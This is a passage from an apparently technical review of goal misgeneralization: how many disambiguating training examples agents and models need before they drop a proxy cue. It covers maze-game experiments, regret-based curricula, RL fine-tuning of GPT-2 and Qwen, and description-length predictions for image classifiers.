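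The sorting of levels is approximate. In Cheese in the Corner, walls keep the mouse from reaching the cheese in about 7 percent of the levels with randomly placed cheese, so it can't learn anything about the cheese from those levels.

### Doses under ordinary training

Ordinary training here means *domain randomization*. The program draws 256 new levels from a fixed mixture, the mouse takes 128 steps in each, PPO updates the network, and the cycle repeats. Every level gets the same number of steps, so distinguishing levels make up the same share of training steps as of levels, which may not have been true in CoinRun.

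Training lasted 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million levels, in each of the two cheese games, and 400 million steps, or about 3.1 million levels, in Keys and Chests. Multiplying each level count by the share of levels that were distinguishing gives the number of distinguishing levels.

| Share of distinguishing levels | How often one appears | Total in the cheese games | Total in Keys and Chests |
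|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Once in 391 batches | 16 | 31 |
| 0.01% | Once in 39 batches | 156 | 313 |
| 0.1% | Once in 4 batches | 1,563 | 3,125 |
| 1% | 2.6 per batch | 15,625 | 31,250 |
| 10% | 26 per batch | 156,250 | 312,500 |

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, the mouse misgeneralized unless at least about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing, five times the share that greatly improved agents in CoinRun. At 10 percent, it saw more than 100,000 distinguishing levels during training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent, or some 16,000 levels, was enough for the mouse to follow the cheese. These thresholds are approximate because Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged them from curves of average reward, without a numerical criterion.

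They also checked that low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from poor play. At every share up to 10 percent, the mouse did well on levels that don't distinguish the goals. When it earned little on distinguishing levels, it scored highly on the proxy. In Keys and Chests, they used the average number of keys the mouse carried as a sign that it was pursuing the proxy, since carrying more than three is pointless when there are only three chests.

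The change from corner to cheese was gradual. For each share, one trained mouse was tested on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. At higher shares, the mouse reached the cheese in more positions but still missed it in some. An intermediate average score can therefore come from a mouse that goes to the cheese when it is in one part of the maze and ignores it in another.

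### What differs between the cues

Cheese in the Corner probably needs more distinguishing levels than Cheese on a Dish because the mouse has more left to learn from them. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and dish can be anywhere even when they are together, so the mouse learns to reach every part of the maze. Distinguishing levels only have to teach it which object matters. In Cheese in the Corner, the other levels teach it only how to get to the top left, so distinguishing levels have to teach it both that the cheese matters and how to reach the rest of the maze. If so, some of the distinguishing levels needed in Cheese in the Corner go toward teaching navigation.

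Keys and Chests may need a large dose of distinguishing levels because following the proxy reduces the mouse's reward less than it does in Cheese in the Corner. A reward loses 0.1 percent of its value with each step of delay, so opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5 percent. The mouse loses the full value only if it runs out of time. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere.

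The cleanest comparison varies the number of grids that mark the dish. With a single grid, ordinary training was fairly robust to misgeneralization even at small shares of distinguishing levels. Extra copies made training much more likely to produce a mouse that followed the dish. The copies only made the dish more prominent in the input, without changing the rule "go to the dish" or the reward for ignoring it. This resembles what Lovering and colleagues found with text, where a proxy that was easy to extract raised the threshold, although nobody measured code lengths for the dish and the cheese.

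Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found other differences in how strongly features attract an agent. They trained agents in small mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. The agents tended to follow the shape of their training goal more than its color. Crosses attracted agents most strongly, and black attracted them least. For agents trained on a single goal, nothing in training separated shape from color, so these preferences formed with zero disambiguating examples.

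Brown and Young then trained some of the agents on a second goal. Features of the first goal continued to attract them, and if the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. Disambiguating levels might therefore be less effective if they are introduced only after an agent has learned a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included theirs from the start, so their thresholds don't show whether timing matters.

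### Tolerance and stakes in Theorem 1

A numerical example illustrates Theorem 1, their result about training with a small share of distinguishing levels. Suppose 3 percent of the training levels are distinguishing and the best possible mouse earns 0.8 in every level, out of a maximum of 1. Suppose also that training may stop once the average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible.

1. In the other 97 percent of levels, pursuing the proxy as well as possible also earns the full 0.8.
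2. In the distinguishing levels, suppose a mouse that follows the proxy earns nothing.
3. Its average reward in training is 0.97 × 0.8, or 0.776. That is only 0.024 below the best possible, so training may stop with this mouse.
4. If 90 percent of the levels it faces after training are distinguishing, it earns an average of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08.

This mouse has a loss of 0.8 in each distinguishing level, so it stays within the tolerance as long as those levels make up at most 6.25 percent of all levels. Theorem 1 guarantees this only up to 5 percent, because it also covers the largest possible loss, which is 1.

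This threshold depends only on the tolerance and the stakes, not on the complexity of either cue. "Go to the corner" and an elaborate rule about keys would have the same threshold if following them lost the same amount of reward.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that the mouse learns the intended goal. With 10 percent distinguishing levels, a mouse that fails in half of them loses an average of 0.04, which is within the tolerance. The blind spots in Cheese in the Corner are consistent with this.

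The experiments suggest that this account is incomplete. In either cheese game, a mouse that always follows the proxy can lose the entire reward of a distinguishing level, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same training length for both. If the tolerance were also the same, the thresholds should be similar, but they differ about tenfold. Adding copies of the dish grid also changed which goal the mouse learned without changing how much reward it could lose. Training might come closer to the best possible reward in some cases than in others. The tolerance would then depend on how hard the cues are to learn, but Theorem 1 takes the tolerance as given.

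### Longer training and a term for complexity

Training for longer should reduce the tolerance, since the average reward gets closer to its maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, extending ordinary training from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps with three random seeds. With 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. As the share fell below 0.1 percent, the extra training had less effect.

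The number of distinguishing levels may explain this better than their share. After 1.5 billion steps at 0.1 percent, the mouse had seen about 11,700 of them, not far below the 15,600 it saw in the shorter run at 1 percent. At 0.01 percent, even the longest run included only about 1,200. A threshold between 1,600 and 11,700 levels would fit these results. But that range is wide, and the results come from only three seeds and one game, so they don't show that the count alone matters.

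Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a theoretical reason to expect something close to a fixed count. Their theory uses *regret*, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the best possible reward. It describes an idealized learner that weighs the regret of each policy against its complexity. For a simple policy with high regret and a complex one with low regret, the learner switches to the complex policy after n episodes, where

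n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret)

The formula ignores smaller terms. The measure of complexity is the *local learning coefficient*. Roughly, it is lower when more of the nearby settings of the network's weights work almost equally well.

Suppose the intended policy is 200 units more complex than the proxy policy, and the proxy policy loses half a point of reward in every distinguishing level. The proxy policy's average regret is then higher than the intended policy's by half the share of distinguishing levels.

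| Share of distinguishing levels | Difference in average regret | Episodes before the switch | Distinguishing episodes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 43,000 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 527,000 | 5,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 6.3 million | 6,300 |

The share falls a hundredfold, but the number of distinguishing episodes rises by only about half. Doubling the difference in complexity slightly more than doubles that number. For this learner, the number needed depends on complexity, the stakes and the length of training.

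Elliott and colleagues measured complexity in a version of Cheese in the Corner without interior walls. The mouse usually moved up or left at random at first, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks trained with 60 percent distinguishing levels, the average complexity was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. By this measure, going to the cheese is about 2.6 times as complex a policy as going to the corner.

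These measurements support the idea that the mouse learns the simpler policy first, but they don't test the formula for the dose. In the runs used to study when the stages began, 40 to 70 percent of levels were distinguishing, well above the range in which the mouse ended up with the proxy in the earlier experiments. The coefficient also describes the whole policy, including the skill of getting to every square, not just the cue. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between their idealized learner and ordinary training is still an open problem.

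### Choosing levels by regret

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in a distinguishing level and almost none in a level with the cheese in the corner. An algorithm that searches for high-regret levels can therefore find distinguishing levels without any information about the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result (Theorem 2) for training that minimizes regret on the worst mixture an adversary could choose, instead of maximizing average reward over a fixed mixture. In the example above, the adversary can choose a mixture made up entirely of distinguishing levels, where the mouse that follows the proxy has a regret of 0.8. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so training can't stop with that mouse. A mouse that meets the tolerance is within 0.05 of the best possible average reward on any mixture of levels, including that one.

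This guarantee does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original mixture. It does require that the adversary can choose any level and that the mouse can see everything relevant about the level it is in. If the adversary only comes within 0.1 of the highest possible regret, for example, the guarantee weakens from 0.05 to 0.15.

Choosing levels by low reward would be a poor substitute for choosing them by high regret. As *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes, regret gives low priority to unsolvable levels, since even the best policy earns nothing there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by low reward in Cheese in the Corner, around 80 percent of the selection was unsolvable for most mixtures, compared with only about 18 percent of all levels with cheese in the corner. The mouse failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

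They tested two practical methods:

- *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the original mixture, estimates the mouse's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret. In the version they used, the mouse trains only on levels from the store.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, the alterations could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

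Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest reward the mouse has earned in a level minus the average reward it earns there now. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a program that solves each maze to calculate the highest possible reward exactly. That is feasible in a small grid, but not in most environments where people would want to use these methods.

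In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations of method and regret estimate prevented misgeneralization when distinguishing levels made up 1 percent of training, while ordinary training needed 10 percent. Some combinations worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust.

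### The share supplied and the share received

In nearly every case, PLR and ACCEL trained the mouse on a larger share of distinguishing levels than the experimenter put in the original mixture. The lower thresholds therefore do not mean that the mouse learned the intended goal from a tiny share of such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the shares used in training without listing the values, but their settings limit how far PLR can raise the share.

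PLR draws two batches of new levels for every batch it trains on, or about 3.1 million new levels over 200 million training steps. The table shows how many of them are distinguishing, and how much of the store those levels could fill if PLR kept them all.

| Share supplied | Distinguishing levels drawn by PLR | Largest possible share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 31 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 313 | 7.6% |
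| 0.1% | 3,125 | 76% |
| 1% | 31,250 | 100% |

At a supplied share of 0.001 percent, PLR could in principle multiply the share of distinguishing levels almost 800 times, and they would still fill less than 1 percent of its store. The mouse may meet these levels more often than that, because PLR replays high-regret levels more frequently. But PLR can't keep a level it hasn't drawn, which helps explain why the received share fell along with the supplied share and why PLR still had a threshold despite Theorem 2.

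ACCEL can multiply a distinguishing level by making altered copies of it. At a rate of 0.001 percent, it drew only about 16 distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner. Its alterations never moved the cheese, so the mouse trained with cheese in at most about 16 places outside the corner. When ACCEL used exact regret, the mouse still did well when the cheese could be anywhere. Apparently, frequent practice with a few cheese positions in altered mazes was enough for it to learn a fairly general rule.

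A related experiment restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner. In some cases, PLR and ACCEL still produced a mouse that found the cheese throughout the maze. Ordinary training failed for every size of region, even when the region covered the whole maze. The share of distinguishing levels was evidently too low for ordinary training, so the experiment can't show whether more varied cheese positions would reduce the share it needs.

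The share of distinguishing levels supplied is a poor measure of how hard it is to move a network off a cue. When that share was 1 percent, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner learned the proxy under ordinary training but the intended goal under PLR, with the same cues, network and rewards. A fair comparison between cues has to use the share of distinguishing levels the network actually trained on. Even then, the training methods aren't fully equivalent, because PLR and ACCEL also choose which distinguishing levels to repeat and when.

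### When choosing by regret fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training because the estimate compares the mouse's average result with its own best result. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a distinguishing level but has never opened more than one, and now opens 0.9 on average. Its true regret is about 2, but the estimate is 0.1. In an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5. The algorithm then favors the ordinary level, although the mouse has far more to learn from the distinguishing level.

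Lucky results are rare in the distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests because there are only three chests to find. In the cheese games, a single accidental success is enough to correct the regret estimate. ACCEL made matters worse in Keys and Chests by copying levels, apparently filling the store with copies of levels that had misleadingly high estimates. ACCEL worked well in the same game with exact regret, so the problem was the estimate rather than selecting by regret.

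Researchers are still working on better estimates. *PACE* (2026) points out that the scores commonly used with PLR and ACCEL can be biased by errors in the agent's own predictions of reward. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a different score, *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a level the agent solves with probability p. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. This is a weakness here, because if a mouse always goes to the corner and never gets the cheese, p is 0 and the level scores no higher than an unsolvable one. Occasional accidental successes would raise the score, but no one has tested whether that is enough to prevent misgeneralization.

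When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, PLR could not find any, and ACCEL's usual alterations could not create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese to random places or change the numbers of keys and chests. With these changes, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and could prevent misgeneralization even at a supplied share of zero. The received share was far from zero, because the researchers had supplied the disambiguating data through their choice of alterations instead of the original mixture.

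They could do this without knowing that the corner was a proxy, but they had to let the cheese's position vary. In a larger environment, it may be harder to guess which changes matter. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also argues that useful levels become harder to find by random sampling as environments grow, and proposes generating parts of a level as the agent reaches them. Any such method needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels it finds. If the reward favors the proxy there, more practice on those levels will strengthen the wrong goal.

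## The same test when language models are tuned by reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a network extracts each cue, but only in networks trained on labels. Nobody measured code lengths for the coin and corner cues in the game agents, which learned from reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) combined this kind of measurement with reward training, using GPT-2 and prompts that contained graded pairs of cues. Again, the model needed more disambiguating examples when the intended cue was harder to extract than the proxy, though the largest amount they report is misleading.

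### Cues planted in film reviews

GPT-2 received a 16-token prompt from a film review and wrote the next 48 tokens. It was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained the intended cue, and for negative text if it didn't. A separate model scored the sentiment of the prompt and completion together, and Cruz and colleagues rescaled the score to between 0 and 1. They then trained GPT-2 with PPO, the same algorithm used for the CoinRun agents. Because ordinary GPT-2 tends to write positive text, they started from a version without that bias.

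In one pair, each prompt opens with a rating out of ten. A high rating is the intended cue, and the word "review" after the rating is the proxy. Prompts starting "9/10 review:" or "2/10:" are ambiguous. A prompt starting "2/10 review:" is disambiguating because it has the proxy but calls for negative text. Prompts like "9/10:", with only the intended cue, appeared in the tests but never in training.

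Disambiguating prompts made up 0, 1, 5, 20 or 50 percent of the 24,576 training prompts. One percent was 246 prompts, twelve times as many as the same share in Lovering and colleagues' English experiments. Training ran for 200 batches of 256 prompts, or about two passes through the data. At 1 percent, a batch had two or three disambiguating prompts.

The last column of the table gives the lowest dose at which GPT-2 earned high reward on prompts with only the proxy.

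| Intended cue | Proxy | Intended cue, bits | Proxy, bits | Ratio of proxy to intended | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | Starts with "-" | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$", placed second if "#" is present | "#" | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | 0 |
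| "$", placed first | "#" | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Starts with "-" | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | 0 |

A second set of runs controlled toxicity instead of sentiment, with 19,968 shorter prompts and four pairs whose ratios were 0.29, 0.45, 2.06 and 3.42. Cruz and colleagues describe the results as similar. They also report similar results for GPT-2-large. They lacked the hardware to measure that model's code lengths, so they used the smaller model's.

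They report statistically significant correlations but show them as fitted curves, without coefficients. When training includes no disambiguating prompts, average reward on prompts where the cues disagree rises with the ratio. The Spearman correlation between the ratio and the dose, calculated from the table, is −0.94, much stronger than the −0.50 that Lovering and colleagues first found for GPT-2 with labels. But it comes from only six pairs, three of which needed no dose, and "high reward" is not defined numerically.

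The pairs at the two ends of the table are also weaker evidence than they seem. They involve the number of spaces, which Cruz and colleagues chose because GPT-2 can hardly detect it, so they were bound to fit the hypothesis, like the pairs with undetectable proxies that Lovering and colleagues later excluded. Without the pairs at the ends, the ratios range only from 0.57 to 1.58. The code lengths also vary enough between repeated measurements that the ranges for the "film" pair (0.65 ± 0.05) and the rating pair (0.57 ± 0.05) overlap.

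### An easy pair and a hard pair

When the intended cue was a "-" at the start and the proxy was the number of spaces, GPT-2 earned high reward at every dose of disambiguating examples. It earned high reward even on prompts with only the intended cue, a type of prompt it had never seen in training.

The rating pair is more informative because GPT-2 could detect both cues. GPT-2 needed a dose of 5 percent to earn high reward on "2/10 review:". As the dose grew, its reward on "9/10:" rose too, so it was learning to use the rating alone. With most of the other pairs, GPT-2 did not learn to handle prompts with only the intended cue. It may have learned to write positive text only when both cues were present, which fits all the training data. The 1 percent in the "film" row may therefore be the dose needed to learn that rule rather than the intended cue.

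Swapping the roles of the two cues turns the easy pair into the hardest one, in which GPT-2 should ignore the "-" and count spaces. At a dose of 50 percent, it earned high reward on proxy-only prompts, but its reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

The composition of the training set can explain why this happened at 50 percent. Half of the remaining prompts had both cues and half had neither, so at that dose only a quarter of all prompts called for positive text. The next table shows the average reward for two simple strategies, assuming the right sentiment earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.

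| Dose | Follow the proxy | Always write negative text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Negative text becomes the better strategy once the dose passes one third. At 50 percent, GPT-2 stopped using the proxy but did not learn to count spaces, so the experiment shows only that the threshold for counting spaces, if there is one, is above 50 percent. Lovering and colleagues' F-score would have revealed this failure, because a model that never answers "yes" scores zero.

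Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which GPT-2 earned little reward on prompts with neither cue, because training had apparently failed. This rule removes a model that always writes positive text but keeps one that always writes negative text. Negative text is also correct for proxy-only prompts, so the rule may make the doses in the table look smaller.

### Comparison with training on labels

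Cruz and colleagues also tested the four number-sequence cues from the supervised experiments, which had no equivalent of the sentiment pairs. A small 15-million-parameter transformer took ten digits as input and produced five. The model was rewarded for each step up in its output if the intended cue was present, and for each step down otherwise. The proxy was again the presence of a 2.

| Intended cue | Ratio, Lovering and colleagues | Ratio, Cruz and colleagues |
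|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| Starts with a duplicate | 0.0024 | 0.53 |
| Adjacent duplicate anywhere | 0.0015 | 0.42 |
| First number equals last | 0.0009 | 0.29 |

The order is the same, although the ratios for the three duplicate cues are hundreds of times larger. One likely reason is that Cruz and colleagues used ten digits, while Lovering and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers. A network can memorize all ten possible duplicates, but with 50,000 it has to learn what a duplicate is. Whether trained with rewards or labels, the network needed little disambiguating data for "contains a 1" and much more for "first number equals last".

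It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning requires a larger dose. The transformer earned more than 90 percent of the possible reward on "contains a 1" at a dose that Cruz and colleagues write as 0.1. That is 10 percent if the number is a fraction, like their other doses, or 0.1 percent if it is a percentage. Lovering and colleagues' network made no errors at 0.1 percent, so reinforcement learning needed either a much larger dose or about the same one. The two experiments also used different networks and different criteria for success.

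Reward-trained networks differed more clearly from Lovering and colleagues' networks in two other ways. They did worse on sequences with only the intended cue when that cue was hard to extract. At high doses, they also did much worse on examples with both cues, which Cruz and colleagues attribute to reward training being less likely to find the best policy.

### Why reward can be a weaker signal than a label

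A reward scores only what the network produced, whereas a label gives the right answer regardless of the network's output. If GPT-2 always writes positive text after "2/10 review:", it never receives the reward for negative text.

If a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one with probability q, training on a label changes the log-odds of the right answer in proportion to 1 − q. Training on a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one changes them, on average, in proportion to q(1 − q). The label therefore has twice the effect of the reward when q is one half, and a hundred times the effect when q is 1 percent. PPO rescales its updates, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

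This matters for the dose because the model can learn the proxy from ambiguous prompts before it has seen many disambiguating ones. The better it has learned the proxy, the lower q is on each disambiguating prompt, and the less the model learns from that prompt.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a related result for a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. If several earn the maximum, training widens the lead of those that were more common at the start. On ambiguous prompts, following the proxy and following the intended cue earn the same reward, so training favors whichever the model already did more often.

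Suppose a model follows the proxy 60 percent of the time and the intended cue 20 percent, and earns nothing the rest of the time. With 1 percent disambiguating prompts, the proxy policy earns 0.99 and the intended policy earns 1, so the average reward is 0.794. In this example, each policy's log-weight increases at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.118 for the proxy and 0.041 for the intended cue, so the proxy's lead grows at first even though it earns less. The intended policy eventually overtakes the proxy, but training may stop long before then.

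Reward training also tends to keep a model close to where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that a model learning from reward on its own outputs favors solutions that change its behavior least, while supervised tuning can move it arbitrarily far. Cruz and colleagues strengthened this tendency by penalizing movement away from the original GPT-2. The tendency should help if the model already leans toward the intended cue, but if following the proxy requires the smaller change, overcoming it may take a larger dose of disambiguating examples.

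Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that a measure of this reliance fell from 39 to around 17 percent in a model that had already undergone supervised tuning, over 2,000 steps of training with automatically checked answers. But the experiment did not vary the number of disambiguating examples.

### Newer models

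Nobody appears to have repeated the whole design, with graded pairs and a series of doses, on a recent model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. Searching helps with the factual questions and Python helps with the math, so the intended cue is what the question requires. At first, only the factual questions came with the proxy cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

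They then varied how many of the prompts with this instruction were factual. The table shows how much adding the instruction to a math problem raised the model's use of search, in percentage points, on two sets of problems.

| Factual share of prompts with the instruction | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
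| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears once somewhere between 20 and 30 percent of the prompts with the instruction contradict the proxy. If the instruction stayed on 500 prompts, that is 100 to 150 math problems, plus an equal number of factual questions without the instruction. Each row is a single training run, so the drop may be less sudden than it looks. A model trained without the instruction showed rises of 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the small values in the last two rows are probably noise.

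This share is much larger than the 1 and 5 percent for GPT-2's "film" and rating pairs, but the model was also penalized less for relying on the proxy. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model that searched needlessly and still solved the problem lost no reward. When Yang and colleagues deducted half a point for every tool call that another model judged unnecessary, the effect fell to zero on DeepMath and 0.3 points on GSM8K. The instruction still accompanied only factual questions, so scoring the decision to call a tool worked without any prompts on which the cues disagreed.

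Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised tuning with two preference methods, which learn from responses marked as better or worse, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They used Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and planted a misleading pattern in 10 or 90 percent of the training data. The preference methods did better on math, and supervised tuning did better on questions about a document. In some cases accuracy rose with the share of misleading data. The results don't settle whether reinforcement learning needs more disambiguating examples than supervised tuning, because two percentages are too few to locate a threshold and neither preference method rewards the model's own attempts.

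Yang and colleagues also tried other proxies, always with no contradicting prompts. A tag resembling a web index entry raised needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points, while a header from a Python notebook raised them by only 0.5 points. Both are fixed strings at the start of the prompt, so the model should find them about equally easy to detect, although they did not measure code lengths. They attribute the difference to meaning, since only the index tag suggests searching. If they are right, how strongly a model adopts a proxy depends on what it already associates with the cue as well as on how easily it can extract the cue.

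## The dataset size at which an image classifier switches cue

Lovering and colleagues could predict which pairs of cues would need more disambiguating data, but not how much. Marty and colleagues used the description lengths of two rules to calculate how many training images a classifier needs before it switches from one rule to the other. When they trained classifiers to check, the switches happened close to the predicted dataset sizes. The calculation also predicts a second switch in some datasets, where more data moves the network off the intended cue.

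### Two crossing lines

For N examples, the total is L + Nℓ bits, where L is the length of the rule and ℓ is the average number of bits needed to encode each example's label using that rule.

Suppose a simple rule has length L₁ and costs ℓ₁ bits per example. A complex rule is longer, with length L₂, but it predicts better, so its cost per example, ℓ₂, is smaller. The two rules cost the same when

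L₁ + Nℓ₁ = L₂ + Nℓ₂

which gives

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

The classifier switches from the simple rule to the complex one when the number of examples equals the difference in the rules' lengths divided by the difference in the bits they need to encode each example. Beyond that number, the bits the complex rule saves on the examples exceed its extra length.

In an invented example, a color rule takes 100 bits to state and is right about three quarters of the time, so encoding the labels takes another 0.8 bits per image. A shape rule takes 3,600 bits to state but is nearly always right, so the labels take only 0.1 bits per image. The shape rule is 3,500 bits longer but needs 0.7 fewer bits per image, so the switch comes at 5,000 images. The table gives the totals in bits, with the lowest in bold.

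| Training images | No rule (1 bit per label) | Color rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 180 | 3,610 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **900** | 3,700 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | **4,100** | **4,100** |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,100 | **4,600** |

The color rule takes fewer bits to describe than the shape rule, but its total encoding length grows faster as images are added. The two totals are equal at 5,000 images, and above that the shape rule gives the shorter encoding. Below 500 images, sending the labels one by one takes fewer bits than using either rule, and Marty and colleagues regard memorizing as the rational solution for datasets that small.

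If color were as accurate as shape on the training data, both cues would have the same loss per image and the lines would never cross. Adding more ambiguous examples therefore doesn't make the classifier switch cues. Elliott and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning is nearly the same, with regret in place of the loss per example.

### Digits with colors and watermarks

To test the formula, Marty and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST, a standard test in which the color of a handwritten digit can mislead a classifier. The network classifies the digit in a 32×32-pixel image as either below five or at least five. The intended cue is the digit's shape. The digits come from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 examples.

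Every image belongs to one of two groups. In the first group, digits labeled "five or more" are red and the others are green, and in the second group the colors are reversed. If three quarters of the images belong to the first group, the rule "red means five or more" is right 75 percent of the time. Color is then a simple proxy for the label, and the images in the second group contradict it.

The right-hand column of pixels can also carry a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each group has its own bank of patterns, with no overlap. A watermark alone can't be used to predict the label, but it identifies the image's group and therefore how color relates to the label. A network that memorizes all the patterns can get every label right without using the digit. This rule is complex because the patterns have nothing in common, so the network has to learn them one at a time.

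The main experiments use two versions of the task.

| | Color against shape | Shape against watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the second group | 25% | 50% |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermark patterns per group | No watermark | 50 |
| Accuracy of color alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy of shape alone | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy of watermark and color together | No watermark | 100% |
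| Predicted switch as data grows | From color to shape | From shape to watermark |

In the second version, the program flips a label first and then chooses the color to match the flipped label, so the watermark and color together predict even the wrong labels.

The classifier is a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Marty and colleagues trained it from scratch at each dataset size until it stopped improving, ten times for sizes up to 500 images and three times for larger ones. To find out which cue it relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They defined the observed switch as the dataset size at which shuffling the new cue began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

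This criterion is looser than the F-score of 0.99 in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. At the switch point, the network depends on the two cues about equally, so it would need more data to follow shape nearly all the time.

### Measuring the length of a rule

Nobody can write down the rule a network uses to recognize a handwritten seven, so Marty and colleagues estimate the rule's length from how slowly a network learns it. They make a separate training set for each cue and shuffle everything else, so that only that cue is informative. For the watermark rule, the colors presumably have to stay in place, because a watermark predicts nothing without them.

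On each of these training sets they compute a prequential code length, using blocks of images that grow exponentially. This code length covers both the rule and the labels. To isolate the rule, they subtract the loss that the fully trained network would have had on the same labels, which leaves the extra loss from while the network was still learning. For example, if 160 labels take 66 bits in all and the fully trained network needs 0.05 bits per label, or 8 bits for all 160, the rule's length is 58 bits. This length is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

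The loss per example is easier to measure. It is the average loss of the same one-cue network when tested on images from the original mixture.

Marty and colleagues also allow for half-learned rules. A network trained on only a few thousand digits may have learned a rough shape rule, which is shorter but less accurate than the finished one. Suppose that in the invented example the rough rule takes 1,300 bits, plus 0.5 bits per image. Its total falls below the color rule's at 4,000 images, and the full shape rule overtakes it at 5,750. The network should then switch from color to shape at 4,000 images instead of 5,000. Marty and colleagues draw a line for each partial rule and predict that the network will use whichever cue has the lowest line at a given dataset size.

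The subtraction began as a rule of thumb, because a prequential code encodes only the labels, not the rule itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give it a firmer basis in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, where they prove that the remainder is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights under a code matched to the training procedure. The estimated lengths may therefore be too long. If they were too long by the same factor for every rule, the dataset size predicted for each switch would be too large by that factor.

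The proof also assumes that the network fits nearly all of its training labels. A network that uses a noisy cue can do that only by memorizing the exceptions, so the lengths of the noisier rules are less well supported.

### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues varied the share of images whose color contradicts the usual code, the share of flipped labels, and the size of the watermark banks (1 to 100 patterns per group). Across these configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976.

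The paper plots the observed switches against the predicted ones, and the points lie close to the line of exact agreement, so the predictions are about the right size. A correlation alone wouldn't show this, since predictions that were always three times too large would correlate perfectly. The result is stronger than the correlations in the language experiments because the formula has no constants to adjust. It divides a length in bits by a number of bits per image, which gives a number of images.

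Three patterns match the formula:

- When color is less reliable, the network switches from color to shape earlier. If color is wrong in 20 percent of images instead of 10, its cost rises from 0.47 to 0.72 bits per image. If the shape rule costs nothing per image, the formula puts the switch about a third earlier.
- When more labels are flipped, shape becomes less reliable and the network switches from shape to the watermark earlier.
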